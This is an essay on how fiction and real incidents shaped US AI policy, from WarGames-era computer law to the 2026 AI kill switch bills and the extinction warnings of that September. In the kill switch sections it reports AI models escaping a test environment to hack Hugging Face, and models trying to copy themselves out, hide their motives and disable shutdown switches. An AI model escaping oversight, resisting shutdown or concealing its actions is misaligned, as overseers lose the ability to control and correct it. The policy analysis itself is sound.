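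*WarGames* also appeared in Congress, where a 1983 hearing on computer security began with a clip of the hero breaking into his school's computer to change a grade. Rep. Dan Glickman, a Kansas Democrat, called the clip "quite realistic in terms of what real hackers do." Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*, which takes its account of the hearing from a Slate article, concludes that members who knew little about computers turned to a movie for guidance as they began work on computer crime law.

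But that work had already begun. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) is the transcript of a House subcommittee hearing on a computer crime bill held on September 23, 1982. Real hackers also got members' attention in 1983. According to *Attacks on computers*, a summary from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the hearings that year examined a group of Milwaukee enthusiasts called the 414s, and House members introduced six bills on computer crime. The film's effect cannot be separated from that of the break-ins.

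Glickman's subcommittee did not adopt the film's view of the danger. Its report, the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), found that employees with authorized access posed the greatest threat, although the press concentrated on hackers. It recommended a national commission, stronger clearance procedures and better training. Congress passed its first computer fraud law later that year, after studying the problem for about a decade.

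### The campaign against killer robots

Fiction was more visible in the debate over weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. Human Rights Watch published a report against "killer robots" in November 2012. In April 2013, a coalition of advocacy groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a name that suggested the Terminator films even when nobody mentioned them.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, interviewed campaigners and attended their events for a study published in *Perspectives on Politics* in 2016. She found that they were uneasy about using science fiction. It helped them quickly explain weapons that did not yet exist, and journalists were eager for the comparison. But campaigners also avoided it because they wanted diplomats to treat the subject as a question of law, not a movie plot. Reagan had met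 a similar reaction from the legislators who smiled at his summary of *WarGames*.

Carpenter's evidence comes from people inside the campaign, so it is good evidence of how they used fiction but weaker evidence of what moved governments. She later helped run a survey experiment on the public's reaction.

Concern about these weapons predates the campaign's slogan. Robotics researchers and philosophers founded a committee for robot arms control in 2009. The Pentagon issued a directive on autonomous weapons two days after the Human Rights Watch report, much too soon for the report to have prompted it. The directive required weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but did not ban autonomous ones. General Selva's "Terminator conundrum" and Robert Work's remark about competitors who "go to Terminators" date from 2016, more than three years later, so they cannot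 have prompted the directive either.

The campaign helped bring the subject to the United Nations, where governments held informal expert meetings from 2014 and began formal discussions in 2017, but they have not adopted a binding treaty. The campaign's name may have helped it get governments' attention. There is no treaty mostly because military powers do not want to limit their options.

A film can also give a program a name without having inspired it. As Reynolds recounts, *Star Wars* (1977) became associated with Reagan's missile defense plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of the initiative's advisory panels in 1985 for a technical reason that had nothing to do with the name. He thought the program's software, including elements of AI, would not be trustworthy enough.

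### The nuclear launch bill

In April 2023 Sen. Ed Markey (D-Mass.) and Reps. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.), Don Beyer (D-Va.) and Ken Buck (R-Colo.) introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have barred federal funding for any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

Of the bills in this period, Markey and Lieu's proposal to keep a human in control of nuclear launches came closest to the plot of *Terminator 2*, in which Congress funds a machine that takes over the missiles. Its source was existing policy rather than the film. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the bill would have made that commitment law so that a later administration could not quietly drop it. AI also gave Markey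 and Lieu a new reason to restrict nuclear launches, which they had been trying to do since 2016. That year they proposed requiring a declaration of war from Congress before a president could use nuclear weapons first.

The bill did not pass, but a milder version of its idea became law in December 2024 as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The act states that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a statement of policy, not a ban on funding. A month earlier, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon and both presidents had thus already accepted what Congress was endorsing, and that probably helped the provision pass more than any fear of Skynet did.

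### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening scene. Reed said that if Biden had not already been concerned about the dangers of AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film.

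Reed's sentence implies that Biden was already worried. Other outlets made the claim stronger as they retold it. Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" the order. The headline of The Blaze's *Villain in action movie helped prompt Joe Biden's latest executive order* attributes that claim to Reed. The headline of The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* dates Biden's concern to the film, which contradicts Reed's account.

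Biden had other reasons to act. Reed said in remarks reported by IT Brew (2023) that Biden had been growing concerned for months and was particularly bothered by voice cloning and AI-generated images of himself. According to The Independent, Biden had met his science advisers twice about AI, raised it at two cabinet meetings and questioned industry leaders and advocates about what it could do. The film reached American theaters on July 12, 2023. Nine days later, when Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, the White House said it was already developing an executive order.

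The contents of the order also suggest that the film's influence was limited. It covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection, scientific research and workers, as PBS reported, along with labels for AI-generated content. Biden also thought the government had been late to address the harms of social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. A film about a rogue AI might explain some of his interest in safety testing, but not most of the rest.

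The order lasted less than 15 months, until Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. At most, the anecdote suggests that the film contributed to a policy the next president could cancel with a signature.

### Does fiction make bad policy?

Critics of science fiction in politics argue that it leads to bad laws. For decades, films and television have shown computers, robots and androids that rebel or malfunction and kill people, and the critics say these stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. Frightened legislators may then choose drastic remedies. A moratorium on advanced AI could be difficult to lift because people tend to prefer existing arrangements, a tendency known as status quo bias. Licensing could discourage innovation and make companies less competitive.

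Psychologists have evidence that imagining an event or reading a story can influence beliefs. In an experiment published in 1978, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election, and they rated the victory they had imagined as more likely. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments in which people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a child at a mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, and it made little difference whether the story was labeled fact or fiction. These studies measured beliefs soon after the exercise. Legislators have months to consult staff, experts and lobbyists, and a film's influence on them may fade in that time.

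The Fox News commentary goes further and asks policymakers not to refer to fictional AI at all. It compares the practice to confusing a teddy bear with a grizzly bear and points out that most fictional machines depend on energy and materials that don't exist. It adds that nobody discusses tax law or health care this way. But the bear comparison assumes that real AI will stay much weaker than fictional AI, which is the point in dispute.

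The commentary's two examples are also poor. The first is Biden's order, which Reed's own words do not attribute to the film. The second is Sen. Blumenthal's July 2023 statement. The author finds it unclear what scenario Blumenthal had in mind, but the senator had named two, resistance to shutdown and a mistaken nuclear launch.

Defenders of fiction reply that people neglect dangers they have never experienced, and a story can make such a danger easy to picture. Carroll's finding also supports them, because picturing a danger should improve the judgment of anyone who has underestimated it. Ware's 1967 paper had reached the managers of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and the network's chief scientist begged not to have a security requirement imposed on his team. He compared it to demanding that the Wright brothers' first airplane carry 20 passengers for 50 miles. Years later,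 watching *WarGames* was enough to make President Reagan ask whether someone could really break into military computers.

*WarGames* is the best case for this reply, mainly because Reagan asked whether the story was true. Vessey could put the question to officials who knew how to break into computers, and he had an answer within a week. Nobody can check a prediction of human extinction that way. A film can make that danger just as vivid, but a legislator who asks whether it could really happen will get conflicting answers because experts still disagree.

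The critics are right about a particular law only if fiction influenced the decision and made the law worse. None of the four cases clearly meets both conditions. The worst feature of Reagan's directive, the NSA's power over civilian computers, came from the NSA, not the film. The nuclear bill addressed a danger familiar from fiction, but its remedy was narrow and matched existing policy. The killer robots debate is the critics' best example, since the image of an armed humanoid can distract from software that already helps select targets. But the campaign's central demand, human control over the use of force, also applies to much of that software.

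The two presidential orders were also not hard to undo. Congress cut back Reagan's directive within about three years, and Trump revoked Biden's order sooner. But the critics' worry about status quo bias concerns moratoria and licensing systems, and if Congress enacted one, ending it early would take another act of Congress.

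## The kill switch bills of 2026

In 2026 the talk of Terminators followed a real incident, whereas Presidents Reagan and Biden had each watched a film before signing an order. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI datasets, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident."

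Two days later two House members, the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced H.R. 9917, the AI Kill Switch Act. On September 16 Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, and warned the Senate about a model "becoming the Terminator."

Both bills would require companies to be able to shut down their AI models. Most of the House bill has a more ordinary explanation than *Terminator 2*, but both bills can easily be read as Congress's response to the film, in which Skynet launches its missiles when its operators try to shut it down.

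### What the House bill would require

H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to only a few companies. A company would have to comply if it operates a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Personal, academic and noncommercial uses would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

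These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down entirely. They would also have to tell DHS about a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. In writing its rules, the department would have to consider steps short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such a step could disrupt critical infrastructure.

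If DHS determined that a covered incident had occurred, it could order the company to take any of these actions, in proportion to the danger. DHS would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's operating data and its weights, the numbers learned in training. It would also have to notify users where practicable and confirm that it had obeyed the order. DHS would then verify compliance, by on-site inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

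A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If DHS did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

The penalty would be up to $2 million a day for most violations, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that had only just met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from its AI system after 25 days. Trivial violations and technical defects would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovery.

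These provisions give the executive branch a lot of power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says "the catch" is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A company that thought an order was politically motivated would have to obey it first and challenge it afterward. But if an appeal suspended the order, a model that was causing damage by the hour could keep running until the appeal was decided.

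The switch might not work. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* points out that a capable model may know that people can turn it off. Models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere, hide their motives and disable the switch. H.R. 9917 treats sabotage of a shutdown as an incident, but it does not say how a company should prove that its switch would stop a model that resisted. DHS would publish standards for shutting a model down, but they would be voluntary.

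The bill also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. Lieu acknowledged this in an interview described in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), calling it "a difficult problem" because a developer can't fix copies of a model it has already released.

### A poor fit with the incidents

The bill defines four kinds of covered incident. The first is sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction. The second is unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The third is a system concealing its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

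That last definition is much broader than the one researchers use. The agent that ignored the coin and went to the coin's old location was pursuing an unintended goal, and a large commercial model that did something similar in ordinary use could meet the definition. Lieu and Moran presented the bill as protection against "catastrophic harm," but under its definition a loss-of-control scenario need not hurt anybody.

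In another respect the definition is narrow, covering only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. OpenAI's models were being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July, so the company could argue that the definition would not have covered the incident. By August 6, when Lieu told CNBC that Congress had to pass the bill that year, models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked other companies during cybersecurity testing.

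An exemption makes sense because testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a company that had to report every alarming result might test less. DHS could argue that a test ends once the model gets out, since the bill defines red-teaming as something that happens "in a controlled environment." That argument seems reasonable, but the bill does not define "other structured testing," which leaves room for a dispute. The department could not settle it by redefining a covered incident, because it can update definitions only for companies and technology. Congress could fix the problem by adding a sentence that ends the exemption when a model reaches systems outside the test.

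The sponsors also cited two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut them down. PYMNTS dates the shutdown to June 12. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" instead.

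The June action supports the sponsors on one point. The government was already shutting down commercial models, so Congress was deciding how the government should use that power more than whether it should have it. But H.R. 9917 would not clearly have authorized the June action, because DHS could issue an emergency order only after an incident, and the ability to hack is not an incident. Unless the Anthropic models had also done something on the bill's list, the Commerce Department would still have needed its export law.

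### The order of events

The mismatch with the July incident is less puzzling once the dates are set side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Moran introduces a bill on reporting AI incidents |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department uses export law against two Anthropic models |
| July 13 | Date stamped on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| About July 14 | Hugging Face reports the breach |
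| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce H.R. 9917 |
| September 16 | Kennedy seeks unanimous consent for his own bill, and Paul objects |

The draft on Lieu's website is eight days older than OpenAI's disclosure, so the breach cannot have given the sponsors the idea unless they had heard about it privately. The Next Web called the escape "the trigger" for the bill, which is fair only as an explanation of why the bill received attention. The June export controls came early enough to have influenced the drafting.

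Both sponsors had already shown an interest in the subject. Lieu had co-sponsored the 2023 bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons, and Moran had talked at the June 2025 hearing about AI systems that would soon do their own research. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had also released "a very different plan" for similar risks less than two months earlier.

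This is close to what Kingdon and Birkland would expect. The July breach was sudden and harmful, and when it became public, some people in Congress already had a proposal, as some had before the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But by mid-September the breach had not led to a vote.

### Kennedy's bill on the Senate floor

Kennedy's bill was simpler. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the government, would decide when to use it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported on September 15 that Kennedy planned to introduce the bill the next day. On September 16, he also asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent.

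He did this in the week after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slowdown and warnings of extinction had filled the news. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, because he thought it might put a model beyond effective human control. This worst case did not depend on a film. He said he wanted to balance innovation and public safety.

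Kennedy also had a tactical reason for moving fast. He saw the bill as a short-term step because he did not think Congress would pass anything broader. "We are not going to get up off our ice-cold lazy butts," he told his colleagues.

Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, stopped the bill by objecting. He thought an open-ended requirement could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He also warned that Congress could kill innovation if it acted before it understood the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in one day on the floor would be "crazy," according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*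 (2026).

Paul offered to set up a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

Paul's objection about procedure was well founded. A committee hearing would have let senators ask which models the bill covered and whether a switch could work, and there is no sign that one took place. His point about doctors is weaker because Kennedy was talking about advanced models, though a lot depends on how a law defines "advanced." The House bill deals with this objection better than Kennedy did on the floor, because its revenue and computing thresholds would exclude a small company that makes prescription software. But if that company had built its product on a large model that DHS shut down, the product might stop working, so the bill's provision for backup systems matters.

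There is evidence that the bill had little support, though the failed unanimous consent request doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" for regulating AI. The Associated Press had questioned members of Congress the day before his attempt, and Stanciuc relays their answers. Sen. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed unfinished business that included the budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment." Three AI companies had by then reported that their models had hacked outsiders, but this apparently hadn't prompted Congress to act.

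The House could not have acted quickly in any case. On the day of Paul's objection, Speaker Mike Johnson canceled the chamber's remaining votes and sent members home until after the November elections.

### Who mentioned the Terminator

Kennedy himself warned of a risk "we know is real of one of these models becoming the Terminator," according to a Politico report from the Senate reproduced in *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026). Unlike most of the alarmed members in earlier years, he proposed a remedy that matched the danger he described.

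Lieu and Moran did not mention *The Terminator* when they announced their bill, and neither did the advocates whose statements they published. Lieu talked about AI that "can go rogue" or "resist human intervention," and Moran talked about stewardship. A writer for FindLaw, however, opened an article on the House bill with the Terminator films.

After Kennedy's speech, some headline writers also used the word "Terminator." In its full headline, Fox News described the Senate as grappling with "'Terminator' fears," presenting one senator's remark as the mood of the whole chamber. Lower (2026) made the film character the bill's target in the headline *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled*. The Express Tribune described the same floor exchange without the word. Kennedy's office left it out of the headline and opening of its press release, which Targeted News Service carried, and called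 the device "an emergency kill switch." A news search for "Terminator" would therefore turn up a good deal of coverage that framed the two bills this way, although only one of their three main advocates in Congress had used that framing.

The phrase "kill switch" was probably more influential than the film. It describes a remedy anyone can understand, and it suggests that the problem is a machine nobody can stop. Abroad, the phrase expressed the worry that Washington could turn off software other governments relied on. Those governments had just seen the White House abruptly restrict new models. Politico notes that the day before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Reuters reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology.

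### Incident, film or advocates

The June export controls are more likely than the July breach to have shaped H.R. 9917. The bill's emergency order would let the government do openly what the Commerce Department did in June under a law meant for something else, although the order's conditions do not quite fit that case. Parts of the bill do address what went wrong in the breach. The reporting deadline would get information to the government, and the duty to preserve data would help investigators. But these provisions were in the draft before OpenAI disclosed the breach, and the testing exemption is hard to explain if the drafters had the breach in mind.

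The bill's name and its concern with machines that sabotage their own shutdown have sources closer to Congress than *Terminator 2*, though the film could also explain them. Stuart Russell asked senators for a kill switch in July 2023. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, supporting H.R. 9917, cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Much of the bill concerns audits, deadlines, account suspensions and appeals, which the film doesn't deal with.

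The advocacy groups AI Policy Network, Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and Future of Life Institute all supported the bill at its introduction. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* shows that Americans for Responsible Innovation had endorsed it before Lieu and Moran formally introduced it. The groups evidently knew the bill was coming, but this does not show that they wrote it. Showing that would require an earlier draft of theirs with matching language.

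Most of their arguments were not about the end of the world. Mark Beall had warned Congress in 2025 about a race of "humanity against time." Now president of the AI Policy Network, he said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted that companies with good controls would win customers. Only Connor Leahy of ControlAI mentioned human extinction, and he said that addressing it would take more work than this bill. Because the bill was modest, advocates who believe in the extreme risk may have decided that a less dramatic argument would help it more, or they may just have been describing what it does.

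Two other explanations, overriding state AI laws and competing with China, do not explain H.R. 9917 well. Some companies want a federal law to override state AI laws, but the bill has no such clause. Its only limit on state law is to exempt information that companies give DHS from state and local disclosure laws. Supporters said the bill would help American AI compete, but Chinese developers release some of the strongest open-weight models, which the bill does not cover.

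The dispute did not follow party lines at first. A Democrat and a Republican wrote the House bill, and the senators who clashed over Kennedy's bill were both Republicans. President Trump's posts calling the alarm a "hoax" gave other Republicans a reason to distance themselves from it.

### Where the bills stand

The cosponsor list is the best sign of what the September warnings may have added. According to the tracking site PolicyRisk, ten members joined H.R. 9917 between September 15 and October 5, after none had joined since Moran in July. Nine were Democrats. The exception was Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, who signed on September 15, the day before Kennedy's speech.

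The warnings, the August incidents, or pressure from constituents could each have prompted these members to sign. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a script for phoning Congress, begins with the OpenAI breach. The August recess also explains some of the earlier quiet. Members give up very little by cosponsoring a bill, especially a few weeks before an election.

PolicyRisk lists no roll-call votes on H.R. 9917. Kennedy's bill has not passed the Senate, and neither measure is known to have advanced by early December 2026. Both will expire when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first or leaders add their provisions to a larger bill. If they expire, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

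## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and the response in Washington

On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said in a thread on X that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives." He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Congress reacted to his thread that month, having reacted in July to something AI models had done.

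Coxon's thread resembled a focusing event in Birkland's sense because it was sudden and the public and Congress learned of it at about the same time, but it didn't qualify as one because it was a prediction. Within three days, dozens of members had called for urgent action. Models from three companies had hacked outsiders over the summer, so nobody can say what effect the thread would have had alone. The dates do show which proposals were older than the warning.

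### The resignation and the researchers who backed it

Coxon had spent about three years in AI research, the last four months at Anthropic. According to *'A gamble with our lives'* (Hajdari, 2026), he wrote that the company's staff understood the risks but felt trapped in a race, because less careful developers would take their place if they slowed down. He thought the summer's incidents had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace, and that the effort might eventually require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities." This proposal was not ready to be introduced as a bill.

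*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts at least four earlier warnings of the same kind from AI insiders since 2023. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Coxon's post reached a much larger audience than earlier ones, passing 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

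Lichtenberg attributes this mostly to timing, since many Americans had turned against AI data centers by the time Coxon posted. He also points to what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right. Members of Congress are part of that audience, and one who hears the same warning from constituents, reporters and colleagues in a single week may mistake it for several separate warnings.

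People who still worked at AI companies agreed with the thread, which made it harder to dismiss. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, a former government AI safety official who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation that week, expected people to "permanently lose control" of any superintelligence they built without better alignment methods.

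These replies are good evidence that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, as Coxon claimed, but weaker evidence that it will. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgment, because there is no data on how often superintelligence causes extinction. Axios notes that inside a laboratory "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. People outside heard it as they would an airline safety chief's estimate of the odds of a crash. Gary Marcus, who had testified alongside Altman in 2023, was skeptical. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

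On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the AI industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support, as Stanciuc reports. Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly," but his call for a slowdown gave members of Congress something more definite to accept or reject.

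### The first replies from Congress

On September 9 Rep. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. Ted Lieu promoted the kill switch bill he had introduced with Nathaniel Moran in July. Lori Trahan wrote that powerful models were breaking out of their labs while companies raced ahead, and pointed to the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, apparently her bill with Jay Obernolte. Sen. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, said he and Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Sen. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell."

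Most of these members were promoting proposals they already had. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, is dated September 3, five days before Coxon resigned. Some news coverage listed the ban among the reactions to him, but the two sponsors justified it by citing the July breach at Hugging Face. They quoted messages that OpenAI's agents had sent one another during that episode, including "We should obey collective." The messages could have come from a film, though Sanders did not mention one.

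Moran's reply was cooler than his cosponsor's. He wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking." He had written a bill about AI systems that resist shutdown, and he evidently did not think the new warnings called for anything faster or stronger.

Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the newest idea was a bipartisan select committee on AI. Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed one, and Lieu had privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. Some members disliked the idea because it could take work from existing committees. Their objection fits Baumgartner and Jones's account of contests over who controls a subject. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to create the panel if his party won the majority.

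Solender also quoted an anonymous senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee who thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who brought in "extreme predictions like that" usually damaged their own credibility. This is one person's opinion, but it is a rare direct statement that catastrophe language can reduce a speaker's influence in Congress. The member still supported a select committee, saying it would be "a waste" for every office to make its own staff learn about AI.

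The House had four days in session left before the election when Solender's article appeared on September 11, and many Democrats were already talking about 2027. Joe Morelle of New York said that AI should be a top priority "in the next Congress," which let him express urgency without producing a bill that week.

### "Hoax," China and self-interest

President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. In a post on September 14, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). His point about existing power has some merit, since the Commerce Department had used export law against two Anthropic models in June. But Trump has little reason to use those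 powers if he regards the danger as a hoax.

A week later, Trump adopted the word "superintelligence," which Coxon and Christiano had used for a machine that people might lose control of. In a speech at the United Nations on September 22, he said he would call AI by that name because the word "artificial" made it sound fake. He opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology and treated it as a race, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China.

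At a press conference on September 15, Speaker Mike Johnson said that the industry's concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, and that companies that wanted to slow down should do so. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said. He ruled out a moratorium, saying it would make the United States lose its "edge to China."

Coxon had already described the weakness of self-regulation. A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so each may keep up its pace even if it would prefer a slower race. Johnson's argument about China applies the same logic to countries, so it is odd that he rejected it for companies. His argument is a serious objection to a pause that binds only Americans, but a much weaker one to testing or disclosure, which would not stop development.

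Those who wanted a pause answered that Washington should negotiate with Beijing. Sanders told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to sit down with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty. Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." Xi Jinping was visiting Washington that week. An AI agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can detect an improvement in an AI model.

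Several Republicans thought the companies were after money. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Cruz said he had heard "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking," less than two weeks after calling the risk "scary as hell." He meant that large companies were asking for regulation that would keep out new competitors. Sen. Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people came to him "all the time" to ask for regulation, and that they meant "I don't want any competition." Sen. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they would sell later.

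Rahm Emanuel, President Barack Obama's first chief of staff, told the Associated Press the opposite, that in his whole career he had "never had an industry or a CEO ask for regulation." He had forgotten or overlooked Altman, who suggested a federal licensing system to the Senate in 2023. Scott's memory of how lobbying works is generally more plausible, because big companies have a reason to welcome rules that require lawyers and audits small companies can't afford.

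The suspicion fits some speakers better than others. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and some people read Hubinger's post as an attempt to make the company's products sound powerful. Coxon, however, left two months before he would have fully owned his company stock, and told Axios that he had nothing to gain by raising Anthropic's valuation. The warnings also caused the company trouble. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

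Scott also asked why anyone with a family would build something that could kill it. Coxon would answer that his colleagues expected someone else to build it if they did not. A speaker's motive can't settle whether the danger is real, and Cruz may have believed both of his claims, that the risk was frightening and that companies were exploiting it. Motive matters more in choosing a remedy, because a senator who suspects the companies of seeking protection has good reason to distrust a licensing system they helped design.

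The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said at a defense industry conference on September 10 that it was easy to get caught up in this sort of "doom loop," and he described Coxon's thread as a collection of existing fears in one well-written post. He expected the free market, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government to reduce the harms. Michael also had an interest in the matter, because the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on military use of the company's models and had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic.

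Some Republicans rejected the president's language. Sen. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, objected to the word "hoax." But he too wanted the industry to go first, and suggested "a kind of Manhattan Project" in which companies would work out how to regulate themselves. He said Congress could then turn some of those rules into law so that companies that broke them faced consequences. Johnson, by contrast, saw no need for the government to be involved at all.

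The most important dissenter was John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader. On September 14 he said that guardrails on the most advanced models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). Nine days later he told Kight that "the threats are real" and that Trump was "not really dug in" against regulation (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Thune, who has more control over the Senate's schedule than any other member, had accepted that there was a problem, but he did not have a bill that enough senators would support.

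### What was on the agenda

Senators and representatives had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 14 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Apart from the kill switch bills, the main AI safety proposals were:

| Proposal | Problem it names | Remedy | Furthest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | Dangerous behavior by advanced AI, including loss of control | Mandatory testing by the Energy Department | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
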